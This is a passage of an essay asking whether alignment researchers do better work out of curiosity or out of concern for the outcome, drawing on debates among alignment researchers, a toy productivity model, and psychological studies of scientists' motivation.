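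Nobody had programmed the network to use this trigonometric mechanism. Nanda and colleagues confirmed that it did by examining its weights and activity, and by removing parts of that activity to see what happened. They also found that the jump in performance was less sudden than it looked. The mechanism grew gradually while the network still depended on memorised answers, and performance jumped later, as training removed those answers. People who worry that dangerous abilities might appear in AI without warning have a reason to care about this finding, but people without such worries can enjoy it too.

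In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda extended the result from addition to other group operations, such as shuffling a set of objects. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) used a network simple enough that the right weights could be calculated by hand. Researchers then found that different training settings produced different mechanisms for the same task, and the 2025 paper looked for a single abstract algorithm behind them. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the trigonometric mechanism in a type of network that generates images. Levine also describes a theorem by Marchetti and colleagues under which certain networks must learn this kind of structure, but nobody can yet predict which version of it a particular training run will produce.

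Interpretability researchers often find that a practical question about AI turns into mathematics they recognise. For example, networks seem to store far more concepts than they have dimensions. One hypothesis is that each concept has its own direction and these directions overlap slightly. In a flat plane, which has room for only two perpendicular directions, a small network may arrange five concepts as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, so a reading of one concept picks up about 31% of its neighbour. This interference does little harm if few concepts are active at once. The arrangement resembles the way electric charges spread out on a sphere, which mathematicians studied long before neural networks existed.

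### What people enjoy about it

In 2026 Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind researcher who now works on agent foundations, published a retrospective on the alignment field that praised the cooperation result as a deep insight. One reader objected. They had been in agent foundations from very early on and mentioned that the cooperation paper cites them for its main result, which identifies them as Slepnev. Slepnev saw little connection between agent foundations and the AI systems companies are now developing, and called the field "'only' an extremely fun field of math/philosophy". Slepnev loved doing it, disliked overselling, and left it to others to decide whether the work deserved money or prestige.

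This is an especially pure example of the interest motive. It is also unusually believable, because people rarely play down the importance of their own best-known result. Another participant in the discussion had joined MIRI as a research associate, hoping to do the mathematics of decision theory. The associate found less of it than expected, was overwhelmed by the many emails about saving the world, and left later that year.

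"Interest" covers several pleasures, however. Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist who won the Fields Medal in July 2026, has often found beauty in mathematics but isn't driven by it. "When you're zoomed in, you just want to win," he told Quanta Magazine in *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026). The mathematician Pierre Deligne spoke of earning a living "by playing", according to Fortune (2026). Others mainly want to understand how something works. Outsiders struggle to tell these pleasures from one another, or from concern about the outcome, and people still argue about which of them moved Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability.

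### Is the knowledge valuable in itself?

Slepnev left open whether work like this deserves support. One argument for supporting it is that understanding is worth having even if nobody uses it. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Both examples do well by that standard. The FairBot proof explains how agents can rely on each other without being copies, and the work of Nanda and colleagues explains a mechanism that humans caused but did not design. If it is worth knowing how galaxies form, it is surely worth knowing whether and how a trained network thinks.

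The results are also useful outside alignment. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses modular addition as a case study of how networks learn algorithms, a question philosophers can ask without taking a view on existential risk.

I find this argument convincing as far as it goes, but it applies just as well to other subjects worth understanding, such as knot theory and the history of Byzantium. The value of knowledge for its own sake can justify a university post in agent foundations, but it gives no reason to hurry or to choose the subject over another that is equally deep.

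Bostrom made a sharper objection in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a discovery makes knowledge available earlier than it would otherwise have been, so the discoverer should get credit only for the time gained. If a theorem is worth one unit for every year that people have it, someone who proves it in 2026, when a rival would have proved it in 2029, adds three units, however brilliant the proof and however long it stays in use. Bostrom repeated a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal shows that the winner could have done something important but didn't.

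The calculation gives a very different result for problems that have a deadline. Suppose somebody will build a dangerous AI system in 2030, and one safety method would make it safe.

| Found in | Would otherwise have arrived in | What the discoverer adds |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2029 | Two years of convenience |
| 2029 | 2031 | Everything that the system would have destroyed |
| 2031 | 2050 | Nothing |

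Bostrom concluded that people should put off some of the eternal questions, which later and perhaps cleverer minds can answer, and work on questions that need answers before superintelligence arrives.

The usual reply is that nobody knows in advance which knowledge will matter. Löb wasn't thinking about AI agents in 1955, but the FairBot proof depends on his theorem. Bostrom could answer that agent foundations didn't need the theorem until about 2010, and that another logician would almost certainly have found it by then. That seems right for Löb's theorem, but the argument depends on there being many other logicians. In a field of a few hundred people, if one researcher doesn't answer a neglected question, it may be a long time before another does.

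The argument also leaves out what the discoverer gets from the work. For someone like Slepnev, part of the value is in working out the result, and an earlier proof by somebody else would spoil that. This is a good reason for a person to do mathematics, but it gives other people little reason to treat the work as urgent.

### When AI solves the problem first

Bostrom's "cleverer minds" have arrived sooner than most mathematicians expected. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, reports that the formal proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) had already described mathematicians' "grief, anger, and a desperate search for fresh ideas" in October.

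A person who proves a theorem that an AI system would have proved next year brings the result forward by at most a year. This lowers the value of human discoveries throughout pure mathematics, and just as much in the well-defined parts of alignment. GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in Critch's proof and also proposed a repair. Levine's list of open problems began with about 200 pages that Claude Fable 5 wrote in one night while Levine slept. Solving alignment problems faster could be very good for safety, but the systems that make this possible may also bring the deadline closer. The benefit depends on whether they bring the solutions forward by more than the deadline.

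AI threatens some pleasures of research more than others, and the pleasure of being first is the most exposed. Tsimerman saw this early, writing in May 2026 that many people enjoy mathematics mainly through solving problems and may not want to do it any more if this disappears. The pleasure of playing should hold up better. As Fortune points out, people kept playing chess after a computer beat Garry Kasparov. The public may not want to pay salaries for play, though. The pleasure of understanding survives too, since 17 million lines of Lean leave plenty to understand. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) argues that human understanding was always the real product and that theorems are what it leaves behind. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) urges mathematicians to stop asking what will happen to mathematics and decide what they want it to be.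 But Fable's 200 pages suggest that AI can already help to choose the questions as well.

Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years ago, even sceptical computer scientists would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI started solving the most famous open problems in mathematics. Now that AI is producing proofs, someone who loved those problems has less reason to work on them and more reason to worry about AI.

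Tsimerman is the best-known person to have made that switch. On winning the medal, he announced that he was leaving the University of Toronto to work on AI safety at OpenAI. He considers safety the most important question of our time and an AI lab the best place for him to work on it, according to Rieger (2026), in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*. He told Quanta Magazine that mathematicians could help prove that systems of many AI agents will not act in unintended ways, because the stakes are so high that "we need a very high level of assurance". These are reasons of duty. But he also expected AI to be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years, and had stopped taking graduate students, so his old work was losing its appeal. His concern about safety isn't simply a substitute for that work, since he had co-written a paper the year before on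 futures in which AI kills most or all of humanity. The podcast TOE describes the move as temporary and says that he is grieving even as he makes it. Somebody moved by duty alone would have little to grieve for, since the theorems would still be proved if a machine proved them first.

Levine also appeals to duty, but pairs the appeal with mathematical puzzles. *Math for AI safety* distinguishes "artisanal" mathematicians, who value theorems for their beauty and the understanding they give, from "industrial" ones, who embrace AI as a collaborator, and "civic" ones, who seek the problems whose solution would most benefit humanity. Levine traces the civic attitude to "a sense of duty to community". The paper is organised by mathematical field, so readers can turn straight to the kind of mathematics they already like, and its open problems require no experience in AI safety. More than ten years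 ago, MIRI used well-posed problems in much the same way to try to recruit people.

It is hard to say how many others are following. A postdoc in mathematical physics, replying to the forum post *Mathematicians are feeling the doom*, said they were leaving for AI safety. The post is by an academic mathematician who mostly wants to stop people from speeding up AI and counts getting them to do alignment research as a bonus. It complains that leading mathematicians are joining OpenAI "without even having considered x-risk for five minutes", so a mathematician's move to an AI company is weak evidence of concern about AI. Many who make that move are probably just going where the interesting mathematics now happens.

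Most of the public protest has been about protecting mathematics. In September 2026, 25 Fields medallists signed a declaration against the way AI companies were pushing into the subject. Tao (2026) published it as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, where the misalignment is between the companies' goals and those of mathematicians. *Math after AI* (2026) quotes Weinreich's call for "total opposition to artificial mathematics", which includes reserving jobs for mathematicians who avoid AI.

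Mathematicians who turn to alignment may not find the kind of problems they left behind. One person who replied to *Mathematicians are feeling the doom* thought that many alignment problems were either ill-defined or too hard to make progress on. Another, who had worked in the field, said that alignment might look like a mathematical problem but was more of a philosophical or conceptual one. If AI keeps improving fastest where a computer can check the answer, it will solve the well-defined problems first, leaving people with questions such as what it means for a system to have a goal, which they can work on for years without proving anything. Slepnev might still enjoy that work, but someone who only wants to win probably wouldn't.

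## Do people who care about the outcome do better research than people who love the problem?

Slepnev proved one of the best-known results in agent foundations and still regards the subject mainly as fun. A research group with one vacancy may have to decide how much that attitude matters. Suppose one applicant finds neural networks fascinating and seldom thinks about the danger from AI, while another thinks about the danger every day and finds neural networks a bit dull. Alignment researchers disagree about which would do more good. They argue mostly from their own experience and the history of science, since psychologists have usually studied motivation in other occupations.

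### Why wanting the result might help

The idea that the worried applicant would do better work goes back at least to a talk by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. Some people study topics that bear on alignment, such as adversarial robustness or a more understandable replacement for today's neural networks, because the science interests them and not because they are trying to solve alignment. Shlegeris argued that they will probably do a worse job than people who are trying to solve it, even when their topic is useful.

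Contributors to the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, argue that people who want the result are more willing to change direction. Suppose someone who loves type theory, a branch of logic that underlies many programming languages, takes up alignment research after learning that type theory might help. If they love type theory more than they want alignment solved, they will keep working on it even as evidence builds up that the useful work lies elsewhere. For the same reason, they are more likely to pursue side questions that are fun but unproductive.

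They may also leave out the wrong parts of the problem when they simplify it. Researchers have to simplify a hard problem to study it, and what they leave out depends on what they want. Much of the early research on adversarial robustness was about changes to a photograph that are too small for a person to notice but make a network mistake a panda for a gibbon. Limiting the size of the change keeps the mathematics neat, but a real attacker has no reason to stay within the limit. Somebody worried about attackers would be less likely to forget this than somebody who liked the mathematics.

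Managers also benefit when researchers care about the outcome. They can tell someone who wants alignment solved to do whatever seems best, and that person may come up with something useful that nobody else had thought of. Someone with a different goal will use the same freedom to pursue that goal, as long as they can justify their salary with a plausible link to alignment.

All of this compares people who are equally good at research and differ only in what they want. That makes the conclusion almost a truism, because people who aim for an outcome usually achieve it more often than people who don't. The comparison also assumes that people who care about the outcome keep caring about it, but people who take up a problem out of duty can apparently become as attached to it as people who love the problem. Richard Feynman joined the American atomic bomb project because Germany might build a bomb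 first. When Germany surrendered he kept working, and he later said that it had not occurred to him to reconsider. Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned that the Germans had given up on a bomb, but almost no one else did.

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made the bolder claim in *Something to Protect* that caring about something improves how a person thinks. He asks readers to choose between saving 400 people for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of saving 500 and a 10% chance of saving nobody. Many people prefer the certainty and feel it is wrong to gamble with lives. Now suppose your daughter is one of the 500, and she is as likely as anyone else to be among the 400 saved. The certain option gives her an 80% chance of survival and the gamble gives her 90%. A parent is more likely to do the arithmetic and drop the idea that the rational choice is always the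 safe one.

Yudkowsky argues that people abandon a favourite method only when they want something more than they want to be the kind of person who uses it. He grew up believing strongly that he ought to be rational, which by his account made him above average "and nothing more". He improved further only once he had something terribly important to do. He doesn't think curiosity could have had this effect, since people have always been curious and "spinning campfire tales" satisfies curiosity just as well as the truth. He says humanity began to trust experiments over authority because experiments proved more useful.

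One reader asked what people should do if they desperately want to believe true things but have no such cause and aren't allowed to just pick one. Yudkowsky couldn't answer from experience. "Mine just fell into my lap," he said.

A bigger problem with applying the argument to alignment is that wanting to save your daughter improves your methods only if you can find out whether they work. In the example, you can check with a few seconds of arithmetic. When another reader supposed that Yudkowsky got such feedback from his own work every day, Yudkowsky replied that he wouldn't learn whether he had finally succeeded or failed for probably at least ten years. Thirteen years after the essay appeared, somebody asked how it had gone, and another reader eventually answered that it had not gone well.

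### Why curiosity might help

Even Yudkowsky thought that nobody masters the art of thinking without appreciating its beauty for its own sake. Ten years later, in 2018, MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities*, which closes a series on "embedded agency", gave curiosity a more specific role. Standard theories of rational choice treat the decision-maker as outside the world, the way a player is outside a video game. They handle real AI systems badly, because a real system is part of the world, smaller than the thing it has to understand, and possibly able to rewrite itself.

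MIRI said it studied agency ultimately because it worried that developers would build powerful systems while their basic concepts of agency were still confused, rather than out of curiosity. It did not try to link each puzzle to a particular disaster, and it did not expect a robot to run amok because it was "too Bayesian", or too faithful to the usual theory of probability. But a practical aim can make people eager to reach a conclusion, and they then tend to rely on shaky premises, while curiosity draws them back to what they don't understand.

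Suppose a researcher wants to prove that an AI system will keep its goals when it designs a smarter successor. A researcher in a hurry may assume that the system can predict what the successor will do, and continue with the proof. A curious researcher is more likely to stop at that assumption, because it is odd that anything could predict a mind more capable than its own. Stopping delays the proof, but explaining how such a prediction could be possible may be the real problem.

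For MIRI, then, the same person can care about the outcome and be curious at different times of day. Benson-Tilsen (2023), in *Please don't throw your mind away*, worries that many people in the field no longer manage to be curious. Much of the essay is an imagined conversation with a newcomer who is learning machine learning because other people expect artificial general intelligence soon. When the talk turns to what the newcomer finds fun, the newcomer brings up a video of an octopus making a strange swirling motion, perhaps to scare off predators by looking like a big, coordinated army. The newcomer loves animal behaviour but has stopped thinking about it to make time for machine learning.

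Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that urgency can produce real thinking, as when someone works backwards from the outcome they want to the science they would need. It also produces a lot of fake thinking, as when someone answers a familiar question with an argument they read in a blog post. Either way, urgency tends to displace playful thinking, which people do without any justification and which Benson-Tilsen considers a central way that minds grow.

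Part of the reasoning is that people know more about what is worth thinking about than they can put into words. An experienced programmer may sense that code is badly organised long before they can say why, and interest in a question can similarly be a sign that it is worth pursuing. Play also leaves people with unsolved questions that they remember for years and may connect with a new idea. And under a rule that everything must have a stated use, people who want to explore something without one have to give it up or invent a use. Such a rule would lead anyone to make excuses like the type theorist's, so those excuses need not be a sign of the wrong motive, though Shlegeris's side would take them as one.

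Several researchers recognised themselves in the essay. One had decided to devote their life to alignment after learning of GPT-3, an early large language model. They followed whatever was fun for about six months, and later spent two years working mostly from duty. They thought most of what makes them useful to the field came from the fun period, and that working from duty had gradually reduced their productivity and worsened their judgement. Another described mentally filtering every new idea by whether it serves the goal. Nearly all ideas fail, and the few that pass are cut down and distorted to fit. A third explained that this filter is so damaging because even very useful ideas look unpromising at first, so anyone who judges an idea's impact after a few seconds will almost always conclude that it won't have any.

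These people liked the essay enough to reply to it, and they may have cause and effect reversed, since research is more fun when it is going well. A more sceptical reader found it suspiciously convenient that the fun in the essay involved mathematics and physics, which impress people, when most of us would rather dance or play football. Benson-Tilsen answered that the subject was playful thinking, not fun in general. Turning down a two-year surfing holiday because alignment is urgent seems perfectly sane, but it is a mistake for someone to stop thinking about what they are really curious about because they can't see how it helps alignment.

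That is a good reason to leave room for play, but it doesn't show how much room to leave, or that the play will lead to anything relevant to alignment. In *leogao's Shortform*, leogao gives similar advice, but only for people who already have good research intuitions. The most productive thing they can do, leogao writes, is forget about the eventual paper and run the experiments that satisfy their curiosity. leogao also warns that a shocking result in one's own experiment is 80% likely to be a bug. Curiosity therefore has to include wanting to know whether a result is true, not just enjoying the surprise.

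### The dispute over Chris Olah

People debated these views in August 2024 in the comments on Ngo's post *Defining alignment research*, which argued against classifying research by its effects. Nobody can predict those effects well, because great discoveries often matter in fields far from where they began. Physicists who studied the motions of the stars, for example, found laws that apply to everything on Earth. Alignment researchers also disagree about which effects are good, and those who think the problem is very hard tend to regard most existing work as useless or harmful.

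Ngo therefore proposed a definition based on content. Alignment research focuses on the worst a system might do, even if very rarely, and on the thinking inside the system as well as its behaviour. Typical capabilities research aims to improve average performance, and it is enough that something works. Most machine learning research is neither, because it improves performance on some narrow task.

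Daniel Kokotajlo preferred to judge research by whether its main goal is to make AI aligned or more capable. Some people wake up wondering how to train an artificial general intelligence, and he wanted them to wake up wondering whether it would be aligned and how to make that more likely.

Ngo replied that defining alignment researchers by motive gives awkward results. The definition would exclude a person who simply wants to understand how neural networks work, even though many in the field expect that understanding to help, but include a person who trains one of the world's most powerful models in order to study its alignment. Ngo was willing to bet that some of the people who scale up models at Anthropic see their work this way. Such a definition also makes it easy to favour one's own group, although many breakthroughs have come from people whom established scientists disliked. Ngo conceded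 that people with the right motive had tended to choose better research directions, but thought that looking for principled, general research could capture most of this benefit.

Kokotajlo was content to call the pure study of neural networks basic science. He would still like the people who do it to switch, perhaps by studying how these networks work in order to tell what one would do if it had a real chance to take over. He also thought motives were easier to judge than effects, because people usually state their motives, and researchers know their own aims better than they know the long-term results of their work.

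Ngo then brought up Olah, who he thought had done more than almost anyone to benefit alignment. Ngo thought it would be very odd to read everything Olah had written on interpretability and still not know whether he was an alignment researcher. After talking to Olah, Ngo was sure that he cared about alignment, but couldn't tell whether his motives were 10% fascination with neural networks and 90% alignment, or the reverse. Fascination probably played a bigger part for Olah than for most alignment researchers, and Ngo didn't think this was a coincidence. Intrinsic interest seemed to him to be one of the best predictors of who makes the most important breakthroughs, judging by Darwin and Newton.

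Ngo accepted that people who care more will do more relevant work, but thought it more important that interest drives great discoveries and that a community descends into factions if it admits people according to their beliefs. Grants in such a community would go to applicants who knew the right phrases. Ngo thought it was better to recruit researchers by "nerdsniping" them, which means showing them a problem so interesting that they can't leave it alone. Ngo would much rather an interpretability team hired someone who was fascinated by neural networks but didn't think much about alignment than someone who cared deeply about AI going well but didn't find neural networks very interesting.

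Shlegeris would hire the researcher who cared about the outcome. He gave the example of Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher. He thought Marks had a big advantage over most others in the field because he tried to make the techniques useful. Shlegeris added that Marks's work builds on that of people who were not backchaining (choosing research by reasoning backwards from the outcome they wanted).

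Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was harsher. He found Olah's work interesting but "approximately irrelevant to alignment", and thought that Olah's motives basically explained why. When another reader asked whether he was inferring the irrelevance from the motives, he said no. He had detailed models of the alignment problem, and on those models Olah's work mattered about as much as that of leading capabilities researchers. His list of people whose work was more relevant included Christiano, Bostrom, Hubinger and the staff of Redwood Research, so he did not regard only work like MIRI's as relevant, as someone had guessed.

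Kokotajlo thought that he and Ngo had misunderstood each other. He had been trying to persuade people to change what they worked on, and did not want grants awarded by motive. He said that funders should judge whether a proposal looks useful for alignment, whatever its writer intends, and asked Ngo whether they disagreed. They probably agreed on that point, but institutions face other difficulties in deciding how to treat motives.

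Olah is a poor test of either theory because people would first have to agree on what motivates him and how useful his work is. In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he sounds like an enthusiast, comparing the networks to alien organisms that biologists would fight each other to study. But a frightened person would also ask his central question, "What in the wide world is going on inside these systems??"

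People disagree just as much about his results. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that AI will go better if people have interpretability, though he is hardly neutral, since he co-founded the company with Olah. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* compares this line of work to doing particle physics just before somebody starts up a nuclear reactor, which is mainly a complaint about timing. If dangerous AI is thirty years away, fundamental research of this kind could be the best preparation, and a researcher who never thought about the date would have chosen well by luck.

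### Do we remember only the successes?

Darwin and Newton are a small sample, and Ngo chose them because they succeeded. Suppose that, of 1,000 scientists, 900 love their subject and 100 work for some other reason, and that nine of the enthusiasts and one of the others make great discoveries. Anyone who reads the ten discoverers' biographies will find enthusiasm in nearly all of them and may conclude that it causes success, even though the success rate was 1% in both groups. Finding out whether interest predicts discovery would require information about the 891 enthusiasts who made no great discovery, and few such people have biographies.

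Howard Florey and Richard Feynman are better examples for Ngo's case than Newton. Florey led the team that turned penicillin into a usable drug. He later said that he and his colleagues had started because it was an interesting scientific exercise, and that suffering humanity had not crossed their minds. Feynman's career offers a comparison within one life. Exhausted after the war, he decided to go back to playing with physics, and began by working out the wobble of a plate thrown in a cafeteria. He later said that his Nobel Prize-winning work grew out of that problem.

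Newton is also a warning, because he wrote around a million words on alchemy and many more on biblical chronology, seemingly with the same devotion he brought to gravity. People don't hold this against him, because historians credit scientists for whatever they happened to find. Darwin spent eight years on barnacles, and if they had led him to some other great principle, we would admire him for that instead. But alignment researchers need answers to particular questions, perhaps by a particular date. We can learn a lot from the history of great discoveries about how people find something important, but much less about how they find a specific thing in time.

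Mathematicians also sometimes work directly toward a target. In 1949 André Weil stated a set of conjectures about counting the solutions of equations. Mathematicians could see some of the key steps from the start and pursued the proofs fairly directly. Deligne, who spoke of earning a living by playing, proved the last of the conjectures in the 1970s. Evidently a person can pursue a target directly out of love for the subject, at least when the target is as clear as a conjecture.

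In other fields, outside tests make up for researchers who don't care much about the outcome. Many people study cancer to build a career or because they find cells interesting, but clinical trials eventually show which treatments keep patients alive. Methods for controlling AI systems that nobody has built yet can't be tested this way. Alignment researchers therefore depend more on judgement about what will matter, and a mistaken choice can go uncorrected for years.

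Yudkowsky's account of the history needs a similar correction. Astronomers accepted Newton's theory of gravity because it predicted the movements of planets and comets, long before engineers had much use for it. It was more than a campfire tale because observations could have proved it wrong. Neither curiosity nor the desire to help people provides that kind of test.

### Output times relevance

A toy model makes it easier to see what the two sides disagree about. Suppose that

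value = output × relevance

where output is the amount of sound new knowledge that a researcher produces in a year, and relevance is the share of it that helps with alignment. All the numbers here are invented. The enthusiast produces 10 units, of which 30% are relevant. The worried researcher enjoys the work less and produces 6, of which 60% are relevant. The enthusiast's year is then worth 3 and the worried researcher's 3.6. To catch up, the enthusiast would have to produce twice as much as the worried researcher or raise the relevant share to 36%.

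| | Enthusiast | Worried researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Each chooses their own projects | 10 × 30% = 3.0 | 6 × 60% = 3.6 |
| Nobody can tell in advance what will help | 10 × 30% = 3.0 | 6 × 30% = 1.8 |
| A good research lead chooses | 8 × 60% = 4.8 | 6 × 65% = 3.9 |
| A bad research lead chooses | 8 × 15% = 1.2 | 6 × 40% = 2.4 |

When nobody can foresee what will help, caring about the outcome doesn't improve anyone's choice of project, and the enthusiast contributes far more. Much of the disagreement between Ngo and Habryka seems to be about how well people can foresee this. Ngo doubts that people can predict the effects of research case by case, while Habryka trusts his models of the problem enough to call a famous body of work nearly irrelevant. They also disagree about how much enthusiasts produce. If most of the value comes from rare breakthroughs, output means the chance of making one,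 and Ngo may think an enthusiast is five times as likely to do so. The enthusiast would then contribute more even if their work were half as relevant.

Enthusiasts benefit much more than worried researchers from a good research lead. The model assumes that enthusiasts lose a fifth of their output when someone else chooses the problem, but that the relevant share of their work doubles. A good lead therefore raises the relevant output of five enthusiasts from 15 to 24, but that of five worried researchers, who were already choosing sensibly, only from 18 to 19.5. Under a bad lead, worried researchers produce more relevant work than enthusiasts, because they argue or quietly work on something better, while enthusiasts are happy as long as the problem is fun.

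Ngo and Shlegeris could therefore both be right about hiring. Ngo was talking about an interpretability team, which already has a topic and presumably someone in charge of it, while Shlegeris's example was a researcher with a direction of his own. But someone has to be the good lead, and a person bored by the question of what would actually help won't do that job well. A field could make excellent use of many people like Slepnev and still need a few who care deeply about the outcome.

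Readiness to change direction matters more over several years. Let both researchers begin on a topic that is 60% relevant, and suppose that it turns out to be mostly a dead end, after which only 10% of the work on it helps. The enthusiast stays. The worried researcher switches, loses a year to retraining, and then continues at 60%. Over five years, the worried researcher produces 6 × 60% × 4 = 14.4. The enthusiast's total depends on when the bad news arrives:

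| Bad news arrives after | Enthusiast's total over five years |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 |
| 2 years | 15 |
| 3 years | 20 |

So stubbornness does a lot of harm if a topic fails early, and none if it lasts a couple of years. A lead could move the enthusiast to a new topic after the first year, but can't make the enthusiast find it fascinating. If the enthusiast also loses a year and then works at half the old rate, the total is 15, about the same as the worried researcher's.

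A researcher in this model can combine the two types. Someone with the enthusiast's output and the worried researcher's relevance would score 6, more than anyone in the table. MIRI hoped for roughly this combination from people who care about the outcome and sometimes follow their curiosity. Benson-Tilsen would add that a person who tries to have fun because fun reduces existential risk is still justifying everything by existential risk, and may not get the extra output.

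The model also treats researchers one at a time, although Benson-Tilsen argues that following your own sense of fun is valuable partly because it leads you to think about things that others don't. Suppose ten worried researchers start from the same premises and all choose the same approach, which has a 30% chance of working. Ten enthusiasts choose ten unrelated approaches, each with a 10% chance. The chance that at least one of the enthusiasts succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If one working approach is enough, the field is better off with the enthusiasts, unless they all find the same thing fascinating. The worried researchers could also agree to spread out. Some of them would then spend years on an approach they think is less likely to work, but people who care about the outcome have a reason to accept that even if they find the approach dull.

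## What do studies of scientists and mission-driven workers show?

The toy model's scores aren't based on data, because nobody has measured alignment researchers in this way. Economists and psychologists do have data on industrial scientists, army cadets and village health workers. In those jobs, a motive can change how a person works, as when a chemist who loves puzzles picks harder problems. It can also change who takes the job. Suppose a charity pays badly and has very dedicated staff. If low pay makes people dedicated, the charity could cut salaries and get better work from its current staff. If low pay only deters people who aren't already dedicated, the cut will annoy the staff without improving their work.

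### Which scientists file the most patents?

*What Makes Them Tick?* (Sauermann and Cohen, 2010) studied 1,707 scientists and engineers with doctorates who did research and development for American companies. Of the people in the studies covered here, they are the most like alignment researchers. In a 2001 government survey, they rated the importance of seven features of a job from 1 (not important at all) to 4 (very important). In 2003 they reported how many US patent applications had named them as an inventor over the previous five years. The average was 3.66, though 40% had none.

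Sauermann and Cohen then compared scientists who differed on one motive but were alike in their other motives, field, experience, type of research and size of employer. They combined challenge and independence into one measure. The table shows the difference in patent applications associated with a typical gap in each motive (one standard deviation, or about half a point on the scale). The last column, calculated from their regression results, gives the range of differences reasonably consistent with the data.

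| What the scientist wants from a job | Average importance | Difference in patent applications | Range that fits the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual challenge and independence | 3.75 and 3.56 | 19% more | 9% to 30% more |
| Salary | 3.49 | 16% more | 7% to 26% more |
| Advancement | 3.42 | 4% more | 5% fewer to 14% more |
| Job security | 3.40 | 6% fewer | 14% fewer to 3% more |
| Responsibility | 3.35 | 11% fewer | 3% to 18% fewer |
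| Contribution to society | 3.25 | Almost none | 9% fewer to 10% more |

In Sauermann and Cohen's study, scientists who wanted to contribute to society filed no more patents than those who cared little about it. The wish to contribute made no significant difference even when analyzed alone, so its overlap with a love of challenge doesn't explain the result. Scientists who loved challenge did file more patents, as Ngo would expect, but the difference was modest, at 19% per standard deviation. At that rate, two scientists would have to be nearly three standard deviations apart in their love of challenge to match the gap in the toy model, where the enthusiast produced 67% more than the worried researcher.

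Scientists who worked 59 hours a week filed 87% more patent applications than those who worked 40, but differences in hours explained little of the link between motives and applications. Scientists who love a challenge therefore seem to use the same hours differently, perhaps by choosing better projects or thinking more flexibly. Sauermann and Cohen could test only one such explanation, that these scientists learn more from colleagues elsewhere because they go to more professional meetings, and they found no support for it.

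Success might also make people fonder of challenge, rather than the reverse. This is a serious worry because the five years of patents began before anyone was asked about motives. Sauermann and Cohen found that motives were fairly stable, with 77% of people giving challenge the same score in both surveys, and that a good patent record in 2001 didn't predict a change in motives. These findings ease the worry, but they accept that they can't prove what causes what.

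The bigger problem for alignment is that a patent count measures output and is a poor guide to relevance. A chemist who turned down a lucrative coating to work on a cheap water filter might file fewer patents and do more good. Shlegeris argued that people who care about the outcome choose more useful problems, and a study like this could miss that benefit.

### Interest and performance

Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance*, combined forty years of research from schools, workplaces and physical activities such as sport, covering 212,468 people. The correlation between intrinsic motivation and performance was between 0.21 and 0.45, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This means that the more interested of two randomly chosen people would perform better about 57% of the time at the low end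 of that range and 65% at the high end.

Interest predicted the quality of people's work better than incentives did, while incentives better predicted its quantity. Interest also mattered less when rewards depended directly on performance, as with a payment for each item, and more when the link was loose, as it usually is with a salary. Alignment researchers mostly earn salaries, and one good idea is worth more to them than ten mediocre ones, so both findings favour researchers who are interested in the work. However, nearly all the work in these studies could be graded soon after it was done. A pupil who enjoys algebra, for example, finds out within a week whether the answers were right, and can improve.

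Some of the correlation probably runs from performance to interest. A second meta-analysis, *Performance, incentives, and needs for autonomy, competence, and relatedness* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Nassrelgrgawi, 2016), looked at three needs that psychologists think support intrinsic motivation. Across 30,648 people, performance correlated at 0.37 with feeling competent, 0.28 with feeling free to choose, and 0.25 with feeling connected to others. People who perform well presumably feel more competent as a result, and most of us enjoy what we are good at.

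### A band called the File Drawers

Interest seems less closely linked to creativity in research laboratories than these averages suggest. In *The Necessity of Others Is the Mother of Invention*, Grant and Berry (2011) reviewed earlier studies of interest and creativity. In one study of scientists, interest was not significantly related to how creative their supervisors rated them. Among research staff at a chemical company, interest predicted supervisors' ratings of creativity but not how many creative reports the staff wrote.

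Grant and Berry suspected that interest draws people to new ideas, many of which are useless. They thought that people who also want to help others would consider what those others need and keep the ideas that meet it. This is close to MIRI's hope that the same researcher can be curious and care about the outcome, and they tested a version of it three times.

In the first study, 90 security officers at an American military base rated their reasons for doing their work, such as "because it's fun" and "because I want to help others through my work". Nine months later, supervisors who hadn't seen the answers rated each officer's creativity out of 7. Among officers with a strong wish to help, those whose interest in the work was one standard deviation higher scored about half a point higher on creativity. Among officers with a weak wish to help, interest made no difference. A survey of 111 employees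 at a water treatment plant gave nearly the same result, and suggested that the wish to help worked by making people consider others' points of view.

Supervisors may have rated keen, kind employees as more creative because they liked them, so the third study was an experiment. A hundred students had to think of ways for a local band to make more money. All of them asked to do a "music study" that previous participants had supposedly found very interesting. Half were assigned to it, while the others were told that it was full and that they must do a boring "recording study", which was the same task. Some students also read that the band's CD sales had fallen by 92% and that all six members had families to feed. Others read that sales had fallen by 7% and that the members had successful careers in business and law. Judges who knew nothing about the set-up rated the ideas, and interest again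 increased creativity more when the students had a reason to want to help.

These results are more consistent with the patent study than they seem. In both workplaces, once Grant and Berry controlled for interest, the wish to help did not significantly predict creativity by itself, only in combination with interest. It didn't predict patents by itself either. Sauermann and Cohen did not report whether scientists who love a challenge invent more when they also want to benefit society, though they could presumably test this with their survey data.

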